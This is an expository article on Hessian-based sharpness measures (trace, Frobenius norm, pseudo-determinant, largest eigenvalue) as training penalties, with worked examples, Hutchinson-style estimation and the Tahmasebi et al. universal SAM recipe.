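# Trace, determinant and Frobenius norm of the loss Hessian as training penalties

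## The loss Hessian and the numbers drawn from it

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has millions or billions of them. The training loss L measures how badly the network fits its training data at a given setting of the weights, and training searches for a setting where L is low. Large networks usually have many such settings. A small change to the weights raises the loss steeply around some of them and barely affects it around others. Since the 1990s researchers have suspected that the flatter settings do better on new data, and several training methods now penalise steepness as well as error.

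The Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column per weight, describes how the loss curves around a weight setting. Penalising this curvature requires choosing a sharpness measure, a function that turns the matrix into one number, which is larger when the loss is more curved. The trace, the Frobenius norm and the determinant can all serve, but they do not always rank the same network as least sharp.

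### Curvature in a network with two weights

The gradient of the loss L is the vector of its first derivatives, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which L grows fastest, and it is zero at a minimum. The loss Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. For a smooth loss, H is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of each eigenvector is the curvature of the loss in that direction.

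Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and its only training example has input 1 and output 1. The squared error is L = (ab − 1)². *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues, 2024) uses this loss as an example. Every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly. There, the Hessian has the rows (2b², 2) and (2, 2a²), and its eigenvalues are 2(a² + b²) and 0.

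At a = b = 1 the eigenvalues are therefore 4 and 0. The eigenvalue 4 belongs to the direction in which both weights grow together, which moves their product away from 1. If one weight grows while the other shrinks, the product stays at 1 to a first approximation, so the eigenvalue in that direction is 0. At a = 10 and b = 0.1 the network computes the same function, but the non-zero eigenvalue is 200.02. Hessians of this form also arise in large language models. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), a paper on the learned scale factors that multiply weights in these models, derives a Hessian made of such two-by-two blocks, one for each coordinate.

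The second-order Taylor expansion connects these eigenvalues to the loss. For a small change v to the weights w,

L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + (gradient · v) + ½ vᵀHv.

At a minimum the gradient term is zero, so a step of length ρ (rho) along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λρ². At a = b = 1, a step of 0.1 in the steep direction should raise the loss by 0.02; the exact increase is 0.0214. At a = 10, b = 0.1, a step of the same length in the steep direction raises it by about 1. The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer, so conclusions drawn from it apply only to a small neighbourhood of the weights.

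### Why perfect fits form a surface

In the two-weight network, the perfect fits lie on a curve, and the loss has zero curvature along it. Larger networks also have flat sets of perfect fits, with many more dimensions. Each training example imposes one equation on the weights (the output must equal the label), and each equation generally removes one dimension from the space of possible settings. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a precise version of this for squared error and networks with smooth activation functions. If there are d weights and n examples, with d larger than n, the settings with zero loss form a smooth surface of dimension d − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. If the gradients of the n constraints are linearly independent at every point of the surface, the Hessian there has exactly n positive eigenvalues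 and d − n zeros. When each example has k outputs, the dimension falls to d − kn (*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, 2020).

A network with a million weights that fits 50,000 single-output examples would have 950,000 flat directions at each perfect fit. The theorem does not guarantee that a perfect fit exists, but Cooper also constructed perfect fits for layered networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples.

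This surface is called the zero-loss manifold, a term that usually implies the surface is connected, so that a path of zero loss joins any two perfect fits. Cooper's theorem does not prove this, and the curve ab = 1 is a counterexample because it has two separate branches, one with both weights positive and another with both negative. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review experiments that joined separately trained networks by paths of near-zero loss. They also cite a proof by Nguyen that all global minima are connected in sufficiently large networks with piecewise-linear units, whereas Cooper's theorem covers smooth networks. Theorists mostly assume that the minimisers form a manifold, as Wen, Ma and Li (2022) do in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*.

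According to Huang and Deng, the Hessians of trained networks consistently have a few large eigenvalues and a broad bulk close to zero. Whether an eigenvalue is exactly zero or only close to it matters a good deal for the determinant, because a single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero.

### How a small penalty selects one fit

Suppose training minimises L plus a tiny multiple of some sharpness measure. Leaving the zero-loss manifold raises L, while moving along it does not change L and may lower the penalty. The weights therefore end up near the manifold, and even a small penalty can determine their position along it.

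Such a preference is an explicit bias, meaning that it follows from the objective and will appear with any optimiser that minimises it. Weight decay, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss, is a familiar example. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) proposed the best-known objective that penalises sharpness. Its method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), replaces L(w) with the largest loss within a perturbation radius ρ of w. Finding that maximum exactly takes too much computation, so SAM uses the gradient at the point a distance ρ uphill from w. The actual effect of this approximation depends on the batch size.

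Wen and colleagues worked out how precisely one must minimise such an objective before it selects among perfect fits. At a perfect fit, the worst step of length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue, and a step in a random direction raises it on average by ½ρ² times the trace divided by the number of weights. Both increases are of order ρ², which is tiny. If an optimiser brings the combined objective to within Δρ² of its minimum, the loss is within about Δρ² of its own minimum, and the sharpness measure, scaled in the same way, is within about Δ of its smallest value on the manifold. If the remaining error is much larger than ρ², the theorem guarantees nothing about sharpness, because every perfect fit already comes that close to the minimum. Tahmasebi and colleagues proved a similar statement for a wider family of measures that includes the squared Frobenius norm.

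An implicit bias, by contrast, comes from the update rule rather than the objective, so another optimiser applied to the same loss may not have it. Earlier work that Wen and colleagues cite found such a bias in stochastic gradient descent with random noise added to the labels. Near the manifold of perfect fits, the weights drift towards fits with a smaller Hessian trace. This drift also depends on the perfect fits forming a manifold, because a weak bias could not carry the weights between isolated points.

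### What each measure adds up

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries of H. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, or of the sum of all the squared entries, which is the same number. Papers often use its square, which is smallest at the same weights as the norm itself.

The determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues, so a single zero eigenvalue makes it zero. On a zero-loss manifold of one or more dimensions, it is therefore zero everywhere and cannot distinguish one perfect fit from another. People who propose to penalise the determinant normally mean the pseudo-determinant, the product of only the non-zero eigenvalues, as Tahmasebi and colleagues say in a footnote. This definition is awkward because an eigenvalue of 0.001 divides the product by a thousand, while an eigenvalue of exactly zero has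 no effect.

Much of the literature uses a fourth number, the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the direction where it is greatest. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), a study of optimisers, defines "raw sharpness" as this eigenvalue. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names it, along with the trace, as a common way to quantify curvature.

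At the perfect fits of the two-weight network, the Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so its trace, Frobenius norm, pseudo-determinant and largest eigenvalue all equal 2(a² + b²). These measures differ once two or more eigenvalues are positive and one of them can fall only if another rises.

A penalty pushes down on each eigenvalue with a strength equal to its derivative with respect to that eigenvalue. This derivative is 1 for the trace, 2λ for the squared Frobenius norm, and 1/λ for the logarithm of the pseudo-determinant, which is smallest wherever the pseudo-determinant is. For a Hessian with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, the trace penalty pushes on both with strength 1. The squared Frobenius norm pushes with strength 200 on the large eigenvalue and 0.02 on the small one, while the log-determinant pushes with strength 0.01 on the large one and 100 on the small one. Halving either eigenvalue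 lowers the log-determinant by the same amount, although halving the small one makes almost no difference to how fast the loss rises.

At the opposite extreme, a penalty on the largest eigenvalue has derivative 1 with respect to that eigenvalue and 0 with respect to the rest, until a second eigenvalue becomes equal to it.

### One loss, four different answers

A loss with three weights x, y and t, with t above 0, is enough to separate the measures:

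L = ½(t x² + (4/t²) y²).

Wen and colleagues illustrate their theory with a four-weight loss of the same form. The loss is zero when x = y = 0, whatever the value of t, so the zero-loss manifold is a line and t is the position along it. At each point on the line, the Hessian's eigenvalues are t, 4/t² and 0. Increasing t makes the loss steeper in x and flatter in y.

The trace, t + 4/t², is smallest at t = 2, where its derivative, 1 − 8/t³, is zero. The squared Frobenius norm, t² + 16/t⁴, is smallest where t⁶ = 32, at about t = 1.78. The largest eigenvalue is the larger of t and 4/t², and it is smallest where the two are equal, at about t = 1.59. The pseudo-determinant is t × 4/t² = 4/t, which has no minimum.

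| t | Non-zero eigenvalues | Trace | Frobenius norm | Largest eigenvalue | Pseudo-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.59 | 1.59 and 1.59 | 3.17 | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.52 |
| 1.78 | 1.78 and 1.26 | 3.04 | 2.18 | 1.78 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 10 and 0.04 | 10.04 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.40 |

The order follows from how heavily each penalty weights the two eigenvalues. At t = 2, a small increase in t raises the first eigenvalue exactly as fast as it lowers the second, so the trace is stationary. The squared Frobenius norm weights the first eigenvalue by 4 and the second by 2, so a smaller t reduces it. The log-determinant weights them by ½ and 1, so a larger t reduces it. Raising t always reduces the log-determinant, because a 1 per cent increase in t raises the first eigenvalue by 1 per cent and lowers the second by about 2 per cent. At t = 10, the loss is five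 times as steep in x as at t = 2, and the pseudo-determinant is a fifth as large.

This runaway depends on the exponent of t in the second eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue were 4/t instead of 4/t², the pseudo-determinant would be 4 at every t, so penalizing it would not favor any value of t, while the other three measures would all be smallest at t = 2. The example therefore proves that a penalty on the pseudo-determinant can reward unlimited curvature in one direction, but it does not establish that this can happen in real networks.

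### From flat minima to sharpness penalties

The idea that flatness matters predates all of these penalties. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), described an algorithm that searched for a large connected region of weight space with similarly small error throughout. Later authors usually cite the longer journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997). Hochreiter and Schmidhuber considered a box around each weight setting, with sides parallel to the weight axes, inside which the error stayed below a tolerable level, and they trained the network to maximize the box's volume. They expected less overfitting because weights in a wide box need only low precision and so take fewer bits to describe. Since a volume is a product of widths, this earliest flatness penalty was more like the determinant than the trace.

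Their first experiment trained ten pairs of networks on 200 noisy points from a two-class problem where the best possible classifier has an error rate of 9.27 per cent. Error rates were 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum with ordinary training, and 0.00 to 0.25 points above it with the flat-minimum search. The problem was very small, and its solution needed only one hidden unit.

Interest revived around 2016, when Keskar and colleagues observed that training with larger batches went together with sharper minima and larger errors on new data. The following year, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* objected that most notions of flatness are problematic for deep networks, because rescaling the weights can change the curvature without changing the function, as the pair (10, 0.1) does in the two-weight example. Work on penalties continued with SAM in 2020, and *Closed-Form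 Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) lists methods that penalise the trace of the whole Hessian, the trace layer by layer, or the largest eigenvalue. Penalties on the other two measures came later, when Tahmasebi and colleagues introduced Frob-SAM for the Frobenius norm and Det-SAM for the pseudo-determinant in 2024.

Cheng and colleagues separate two questions that this literature tends to conflate: whether penalising a quantity during training improves a network in a particular setting, and whether, across many trained networks, smaller values of that quantity go with better performance on new data. Weight decay often improves test performance, yet the size of the weights is an unreliable guide for comparing trained networks because rescaling can change it arbitrarily. A sharpness measure could likewise be a useful penalty but a poor predictor of test performance.

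## Estimating a sharpness measure by randomly perturbing the weights

A network with d weights has a Hessian with d² entries. *Hessian Surgery* (2026), a paper about correcting trained image classifiers, uses a network with about 23 million weights. Its Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁴ entries and take up about two petabytes at four bytes per entry. Because the Hessian is symmetric, only about half of the entries need to be stored, but that is still about one petabyte. The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights.

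A program can estimate a sharpness measure without forming the whole Hessian H. For any direction v, it can compute the vector Hv, or estimate the number vᵀHv by moving the weights along v and measuring how much the loss rises. Averages over a modest number of random directions can then approximate sums over all d eigenvalues.

### Multiplying the Hessian by a vector

The dot product ∇L · v is a single number, the slope of the loss along v. Its derivative with respect to weight i is the sum over j of Hᵢⱼvⱼ, which is entry i of Hv. So a program can compute Hv exactly by differentiating the loss, taking the dot product with v, and differentiating again. This takes two passes of backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, and memory proportional to d. For the network in *Hessian Surgery*, computing Hv once over 128 images took about five seconds on an Apple processor.

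Language models make the second differentiation awkward, because the fast "fused" routines for computing attention do not support it. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026), which compares the curvature of several transformer designs, uses a plainer attention routine for this reason. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid differentiating twice. They subtract the gradients at two nearby points:

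Hv ≈ (∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)) / 2ε.

Each product Hv takes two gradient computations and leaves the weights spread across processors as they are during training, which made it possible to study models with up to 100 billion weights. In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², both rows of the Hessian at a = b = 1 are (2, 2), so v = (1, 1) gives Hv = (4, 4). The gradient difference with ε = 0.1 gives (4.02, 4.02).

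### Hutchinson's trace estimator

One more dot product turns Hv into vᵀHv, which is the sum of Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all pairs i and j. Suppose the entries of v are random, with mean 0 and variance 1, and uncorrelated with each other. Then vᵢvⱼ has mean 1 when i = j and mean 0 otherwise. On average, every off-diagonal entry of H drops out and every diagonal entry counts once:

E[vᵀHv] = H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + H_dd = tr(H).

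Machine learning papers usually call this Hutchinson's estimator. In their survey *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) credit both Girard (1987) and Hutchinson (1989), and note that physicists used versions of it in the 1970s.

Suppose H is again the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and each entry of v is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The four possible vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) give vᵀHv = 8, 0, 0 and 8. The mean is 4, which is the trace, but each individual draw is off by 4.

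The size of this scatter depends on the distribution of v. If v is a vector of independent standard Gaussians, its components z₁, …, z_d along the eigenvectors of H are also independent standard Gaussians, and vᵀHv = λ₁z₁² + … + λ_d z_d². Each z² has variance 2, so the variance of one draw is 2(λ₁² + … + λ_d²), twice the squared Frobenius norm. Averaging n draws divides it by n. In the example, the variance of a single draw is 32 for Gaussian v, 16 for random signs and 8 for a uniformly random vector of length √2. The variance for random signs is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. Epperly and colleagues therefore advise against Gaussian vectors for estimating the trace alone. The Gaussian scatter can, however, be used to estimate the Frobenius norm, and Frob-SAM relies on this.

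If no eigenvalue is negative, the typical relative error of the trace estimate with n Gaussian draws is √(2/n) times the ratio of the Frobenius norm to the trace. For a million equal eigenvalues that ratio is 1/1000, and a single draw is accurate to about 0.14 per cent. With only one non-zero eigenvalue the ratio is 1, and even 100 draws leave an error of 14 per cent. Trained networks, with a few large eigenvalues and a broad bulk near zero, fall between these cases. The error always shrinks as 1/√n, so each further decimal digit requires a hundred times as many draws. A refinement called Hutch++ uses some of its Hessian-vector products to find the directions in which H is large, computes their contribution exactly and samples only the remainder. For matrices without negative eigenvalues, the number of products it needs for a relative error of δ grows as 1/δ, compared with 1/δ² for the plain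 estimator.

The same products also give the Frobenius norm, because the average of ‖Hv‖² is the trace of H², which equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Tahmasebi and colleagues monitored both measures this way, using 100 random vectors and 1,280 training examples.

### Measuring curvature from the loss alone

Monitoring the trace is easier than penalising it. A penalty has to supply a gradient, and the gradient of vᵀHv involves third derivatives of the loss. Differences in loss avoid this. For a perturbation radius ρ, Taylor's expansion gives

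L(w + ρv) − L(w) ≈ ρ(∇L · v) + ½ρ²vᵀHv.

The first term averages to zero over random v with mean 0, and by Hutchinson's argument the second averages to ½ρ²tr(H), or ½ρ²tr(H)/d if v has length 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) state in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* that the loss averaged over Gaussian perturbations equals the original loss plus ½ρ²tr(H), up to smaller terms. Minimising this averaged loss therefore penalises the trace and requires only ordinary gradients.

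The gradient term vanishes only on average, and in a finite sample it can swamp the curvature. Dividing the loss difference by ½ρ² gives an estimate of the trace whose variance, for one Gaussian draw, is about

4‖∇L‖²/ρ² + 2‖H‖²,

where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm. With a gradient of length 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the first term is 400, which means a typical error of 20. That is useless for measuring a trace of 4.

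Paired perturbations solve this problem. The gradient terms at w + ρv and w − ρv are equal and opposite, while the curvature terms are the same, so

½[L(w + ρv) + L(w − ρv)] − L(w) ≈ ½ρ²vᵀHv.

The third-order terms cancel too, so the remaining error is of order ρ⁴. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023) turned this into a training method in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*. At each step, they average the gradients at w + ρv and w − ρv. The terms +ρHv and −ρHv cancel, leaving ∇L plus ρ²/2 times the gradient of vᵀHv. One pair requires two gradient computations, the same as SAM, and the method can average over several pairs to reduce the remaining noise.

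Pairing does not reduce the noise from using a batch of training examples. If the losses at w and w + ρv are computed on different batches, the difference in loss between the batches enters the estimate divided by ρ². Comparing models raises a related problem, which *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* handles by drawing its batches once and reusing them for every model and measurement.

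### A recipe for other measures

The trace is the mean of vᵀHv, but the way these values scatter contains more information about the eigenvalues, as the Gaussian variance already showed. Tahmasebi and colleagues built a general recipe on this. It has three ingredients: a distribution μ for the perturbations, a function ψ to apply to each loss change, and a function φ to apply to the average. Let

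c = (L(w + ρv) − L(w)) / ρ²

be the scaled loss change, which at a minimum is close to ½vᵀHv when ρ is small. One draws v from μ, computes ψ(c), averages over many draws, and applies φ to the average. In the limit of small ρ, this gives the sharpness measure

S = φ(average over μ of ψ(½vᵀHv)).

The recipe also allows several functions ψ₁, …, ψₘ, each with its own distribution, and φ then combines the m averages into one number. Their choices for particular measures are:

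| Resulting measure | Distribution of v | ψ(t) | φ | Averages needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace divided by 2d | Uniform over vectors of length 1 | t | t | 1 |
| Largest eigenvalue | Every vector of length 1, taken separately | t | Twice the maximum | Infinitely many |
| Squared Frobenius norm | Standard Gaussian | t and t² | 2(t₂ − t₁²) | 2 |
| Determinant | Uniform over the whole weight space | e⁻ᵗ | (2π)ᵈ/t² | 1 |
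| A polynomial of degree k in the eigenvalues | Uniform over vectors of length 1 | tᵏ | t | 1 |
| Product of all (1 − σλᵢ) | Standard Gaussian | e^(σt) | 1/t² | 1 |

The paper's table labels the third sharpness measure as the Frobenius norm, but the formula gives its square. The determinant row requires v to be uniform over an infinite space. No probability distribution has this property, so Det-SAM samples v from a small cube instead. The choice of μ also determines whether a sharpness measure changes when the weights are rescaled without changing the network's function, which is a separate reason to want a general recipe.

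### How general the recipe is

Two theorems in the same paper show that the recipe is universal. The first is that any continuous function of the d eigenvalues, defined on a closed and bounded set, has the form above for some μ, some φ and at most d functions ψ.

The proof is constructive. Let v be Gaussian and let ψ(t) = e^(σt) for a small number σ. Along the eigenvectors of H, the average splits into a product of one-dimensional Gaussian integrals, one per eigenvalue, and comes to

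1 / √[(1 − σλ₁)(1 − σλ₂) … (1 − σλ_d)].

Raising this to the power −2 gives p(σ) = (1 − σλ₁)(1 − σλ₂) … (1 − σλ_d), which is the characteristic polynomial of H with its coefficients in reverse order. The constant coefficient is p(0) = 1, and averages at d further values of σ determine the other d coefficients. The coefficients determine the eigenvalues, which can then be used to compute the desired function. φ includes all the steps after the averaging.

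For a Hessian with eigenvalues 2 and 1, the polynomial is p(σ) = 1 − 3σ + 2σ². The Gaussian averages are 1.179 at σ = 0.1 and 0.870 at σ = −0.1. Raising these to the power −2 gives p(0.1) = 0.72 and p(−0.1) = 1.32. Solving two linear equations then recovers, from the averages alone, the coefficients −3, which is minus the trace, and 2, which is the determinant.

This works with exact averages, but it is fragile with sampled ones. If both averages come out 1 per cent too low, the recovered trace is 3.06, which is tolerable, and the recovered determinant is 4.1, about twice its true value. Values of σ further from zero reduce this magnification, but σ must stay below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue or the average becomes infinite. (The variance of the samples becomes infinite at half that value.)

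The second theorem covers continuous functions of the whole matrix H, including those that depend on its eigenvectors. The proof recovers H entry by entry. Perturbing weight i alone gives Hᵢᵢ, and perturbing weights i and j together gives Hᵢᵢ + Hⱼⱼ + 2Hᵢⱼ, so subtracting the diagonal terms gives Hᵢⱼ. This requires at most d(d + 1)/2 averages.

For a network with 23 million weights, the first construction could need 23 million averages and the second about 2.6 × 10¹⁴, the number of distinct entries in the Hessian. Universality therefore means that a formula exists for every measure, but not that it can be evaluated in practice. Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge that m must be large in general and point out that one or two averages suffice for many familiar measures. The theorems also do not show which measures are worth penalising, because harmful measures have representations too.

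### When minimising the penalised loss minimises the measure

The explicit-bias theorem concerns the objective

L(w) + ρ²R(w),

where R(w) is the recipe applied to actual loss changes at radius ρ. Its guarantee has the same form as the one Wen and colleagues proved for the largest eigenvalue and the trace: an optimiser that gets within Δρ² of the objective's minimum near the zero-loss manifold also gets S to within about Δ of its smallest value on the manifold. The approximation becomes exact as ρ goes to 0.

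The assumptions are fairly strong:

- The loss has continuous third derivatives, and these shrink at least as fast as 1 divided by the distance from the origin as the weights grow.
- φ and ψ have continuous derivatives.
- The derivative of ψ does not grow too fast for μ. Formally, let C exceed every eigenvalue in absolute value, and let M(v) be the largest absolute value of ψ′(Ct²) for |t| up to the length of v. The average of ‖v‖²M(v) over μ must be finite.
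- The zero-loss manifold is connected, and the weights are already in a neighbourhood of it. In the proof, this neighbourhood contains the points where the gradient is shorter than ρ².

The two-weight loss (ab − 1)² violates two of the conditions, because one of its third derivatives is 4b, which is unbounded, and its zero-loss curve has two separate branches. The growth condition can probably be avoided in many cases. It controls the effect of very long Gaussian perturbations, and perturbations of bounded length would need only ordinary smoothness near a bounded part of the manifold. Piecewise-linear units are a more basic obstacle because they make the loss non-differentiable in places.

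The third assumption excludes the determinant in its exact form. For the determinant, ψ(t) = e⁻ᵗ, so M(v) equals 1 for every v, and the integral of ‖v‖² over the whole weight space is infinite. Integrating over a cube instead makes the integral finite, but the theorem then applies to the sharpness measure defined over the cube, which differs from the determinant.

The proof requires a small gradient because, away from a minimum, c contains the extra term (∇L · v)/ρ. This term averages to zero if ψ is linear, but if ψ(t) = t², its square adds ‖∇L‖²/ρ² to the average. With a gradient of length 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, that adds 100, whereas the curvature of the two-weight network at a = b = 1 contributes only 12. Early in training, such a penalty would mostly penalize large gradients. At ρ = 0.01, the proof covers only points where the gradient is shorter than 0.0001.

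### Algorithm 1 and its cost

To minimise this objective, Tahmasebi and colleagues replace the average over μ with an average over n random perturbations and differentiate the result. For a single function ψ, each step of their Algorithm 1 goes as follows:

1. Draw v₁, …, vₙ from μ.
2. Compute the loss and the gradient at w and at each w + ρvᵢ.
3. Compute the scaled loss changes cᵢ = (L(w + ρvᵢ) − L(w))/ρ².
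4. Form the update direction g = ∇L(w) + φ′(mean of ψ(cᵢ)) × mean of [ψ′(cᵢ)(∇L(w + ρvᵢ) − ∇L(w))].
5. Replace w with w − ηg, where η is the step size.

The formula in step 4 follows from the chain rule and contains no second derivatives. Each cᵢ has the gradient (∇L(w + ρvᵢ) − ∇L(w))/ρ², and the ρ² in front of the penalty cancels the ρ² in the denominator.

Each step needs n + 1 gradients. With n = 1 that is two, the same as SAM, and choosing μ to put all its weight on the uphill direction ∇L/‖∇L‖ reproduces SAM. For the trace, φ′ and ψ′ both equal 1, so the two copies of ∇L(w) cancel, g is the average gradient at the perturbed weights, and n gradients are enough. The paper's experiments on image classifiers used n = 1 for the trace and the determinant and n = 2 for the Frobenius norm, and the paper argues that small n gives the expected results in practice.

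### A non-linear φ with few samples

For the trace, a small n only adds noise. The gradient is right on average, and the errors smooth out over many small steps. When φ is curved, a small n also biases the estimate, because averaging φ over noisy averages gives a different answer from applying φ to the true average. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017), a paper on simulations that run inside other simulations, proves that every strictly convex or strictly concave function produces such a bias.

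Suppose φ(t) = 1/t², which is the form in the determinant row apart from a constant, and ψ(c) is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The true average of ψ(c) is 1, so the correct answer is φ(1) = 1. With one sample, φ gives 4 or 0.44, which average to 2.22. With two samples, the mean result is 1.61. To a first approximation, the excess is ½φ″ times the variance of ψ(c), divided by the number of samples n. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) gives the same 1/n rate for the leading bias of nested simulations in finance. *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference* (2025) shows that a negative power of a sampled average is always too large in expectation.

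Algorithm 1 also uses the same perturbations inside φ′ and in the average that multiplies it, so the errors in the two factors are correlated. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Primal Dual Algorithms for Empirical Composition Optimization* (2019) finds that, for objectives with this structure, sampling both averages at once makes the gradient estimate biased. Using separate samples for the two factors would remove the correlation, but the estimate of φ′ would still be biased unless φ′ were linear.

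When n = 1, the algorithm on average follows the gradient of a different objective, because φ′(ψ(c))ψ′(c) is the derivative of φ(ψ(c)). The penalty in that objective is the average of φ(ψ(c)), with φ applied to each sample separately. With the functions chosen for the determinant, φ(ψ(c)) is proportional to e^(2c), whose average is not the determinant. More training steps do not help, since every step has the same bias. The failure is more obvious for the Frobenius norm, where t₂ − t₁² is a variance and is therefore always zero for a single sample. For n ≥ 2, Frob-SAM removes the bias exactly for this quadratic φ by dividing by n − 1 instead of n.

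### What a finite radius measures

Every formula so far treats ρ as very small, but rounding error limits how small it can be in practice. Granziol and Juarev analysed this for their gradient differences. With step size ε, the error from the Taylor expansion grows as ε² and the rounding error grows as 1/ε, so an intermediate step is best. With 32-bit numbers, the best step is between about 0.001 and 0.01, and the error is around 10⁻⁵. With the 16-bit format common in language-model training, the best step is about 0.1 and the error is around 10⁻². Rounding affects differences in loss more, because the rounding error in the loss is divided by ρ². A loss near 1 in 32-bit arithmetic has a rounding error of about 10⁻⁷, which at ρ = 0.001 produces an error of about 0.1 in the curvature.

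How small a perturbation is also depends on its distribution. A Gaussian perturbation of d weights with standard deviation ρ has a length of about ρ√d. For 23 million weights and ρ = 0.01, that is about 48, although each weight moves by only about 0.01. A perturbation drawn from vectors of length 1 and scaled by the same ρ has a length of 0.01.

At such distances the paired difference still has an exact interpretation. For a unit vector v, Granziol and Juarev prove that

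(L(w + ρv) − 2L(w) + L(w − ρv)) / ρ²

equals a weighted average of the curvature along the segment from w − ρv to w + ρv. The weight is greatest at w and falls in a straight line to zero at both ends. So a finite radius measures curvature over a neighbourhood, and the Hessian at w is the limit as that neighbourhood shrinks to a point.

The curvature given by the Hessian can be smaller or larger than the paired difference. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in the direction where one weight grows and the other shrinks. Yet a step of length s in that direction raises the loss by s⁴/4, because a straight line leaves the curved set of perfect fits. The paired difference in that direction is therefore ½ρ², which is 0.005 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.5 at ρ = 1. The Hessian can be the larger of the two when the loss has tiny ripples that barely affect the paired difference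 at a finite radius. For example, the function ½x² − 0.001 cos(100x) is a smooth bowl with ripples 0.002 high. Its second derivative at 0 is 11, of which 10 comes from the ripples, while the paired difference at radius 0.5 is 1.0003.

How much this matters in a real network depends on the radius. Zhang, Li and Ju fine-tuned several pretrained networks, added Gaussian noise to the final weights, and compared the average loss increase over 100 draws with ½ρ²tr(H). They had to adjust the noise to the scale of each network's weights, and the two values agreed to within 3 per cent at the noise levels they tried. A larger radius also strengthens the penalty when the averaged loss is itself the objective. In their test problem with 200 weights, a larger radius reduced the trace more but left a larger error in the loss.

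Cheng and colleagues treat the perturbation radius ρ as part of the definition of sharpness. They scale each weight's random perturbation by the weight's size, and define the finite-scale trace as the average loss increase divided by ρ². As ρ shrinks, this measure tends to half the trace of a correspondingly rescaled Hessian. In their comparisons of trained networks, the choice of radius typically mattered much more than the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue.

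## The case for penalising the trace

Adding independent random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight of a network at a minimum raises the loss by about ½σ²tr(H) on average, by Hutchinson's argument. The trace therefore measures how much worse the network fits, on average, when its weights are slightly off.

The trace is also linear in the Hessian, so a small batch of training examples gives an unbiased estimate of it. Suppose a network has two weights and two training examples, whose Hessians are diagonal with entries 4 and 0 for the first example and 0 and 4 for the second. The Hessian of the average loss is diagonal with entries 2 and 2, so its trace is 4, its squared Frobenius norm 8, its largest eigenvalue 2 and its determinant 4. Either example alone gives a trace of 4, a squared Frobenius norm of 16, a largest eigenvalue of 4 and a determinant of 0. Only the trace matches its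 value for the average loss, and drawing more random directions does not correct the others. Combining Hessian-vector products from two independent batches gives an unbiased estimate of the squared Frobenius norm, but doubles the computation.

### What a PAC-Bayes bound guarantees

Average loss under noise also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limit the average loss on new data of networks drawn from a distribution. Before seeing the training data, one fixes a distribution P over the weights, the prior. After training, one chooses any second distribution Q, the posterior. Then, with high probability over the draw of the training set, the average test loss of networks drawn from Q is at most their average training loss plus a complexity term, up to constants. This term shrinks as the number of training examples n grows, and increases with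 the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, which measures how far training has moved Q from P and is zero when the two coincide.

To apply the bound to an ordinary trained network, one takes Q to be Gaussian noise around its weights. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) shows that the bound then depends on two quantities besides the training loss: the average rise in loss under the noise, which it calls expected sharpness, and the KL divergence. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), a doctoral thesis, recommends expected sharpness over the worst-case sharpness that Keskar and colleagues had measured, because the bound contains the average.

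Foret and colleagues also start from the Gaussian average in the proof that supports SAM, but then replace it with a maximum. The upper bound stays valid but can become much looser. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) reports that the Hessian of a language model with 23.9 million non-embedding weights had a largest eigenvalue of 10.6 and a trace of about 4,900. The curvature in the worst direction was therefore about 50,000 times the average.

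### From the bound to the trace

Zhang and colleagues derive the link for fine-tuning, where training starts from pretrained weights w₀ and ends at w. Let P be Gaussian noise around w₀ and Q Gaussian noise around w, both with variance σ² for every weight. If D is the distance between w₀ and w, the KL divergence is D²/2σ². For a loss between 0 and C and any β between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

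average test loss under Q ≤ (1/β) × average training loss under Q + C(KL + log(1/δ)) / (2β(1 − β)n).

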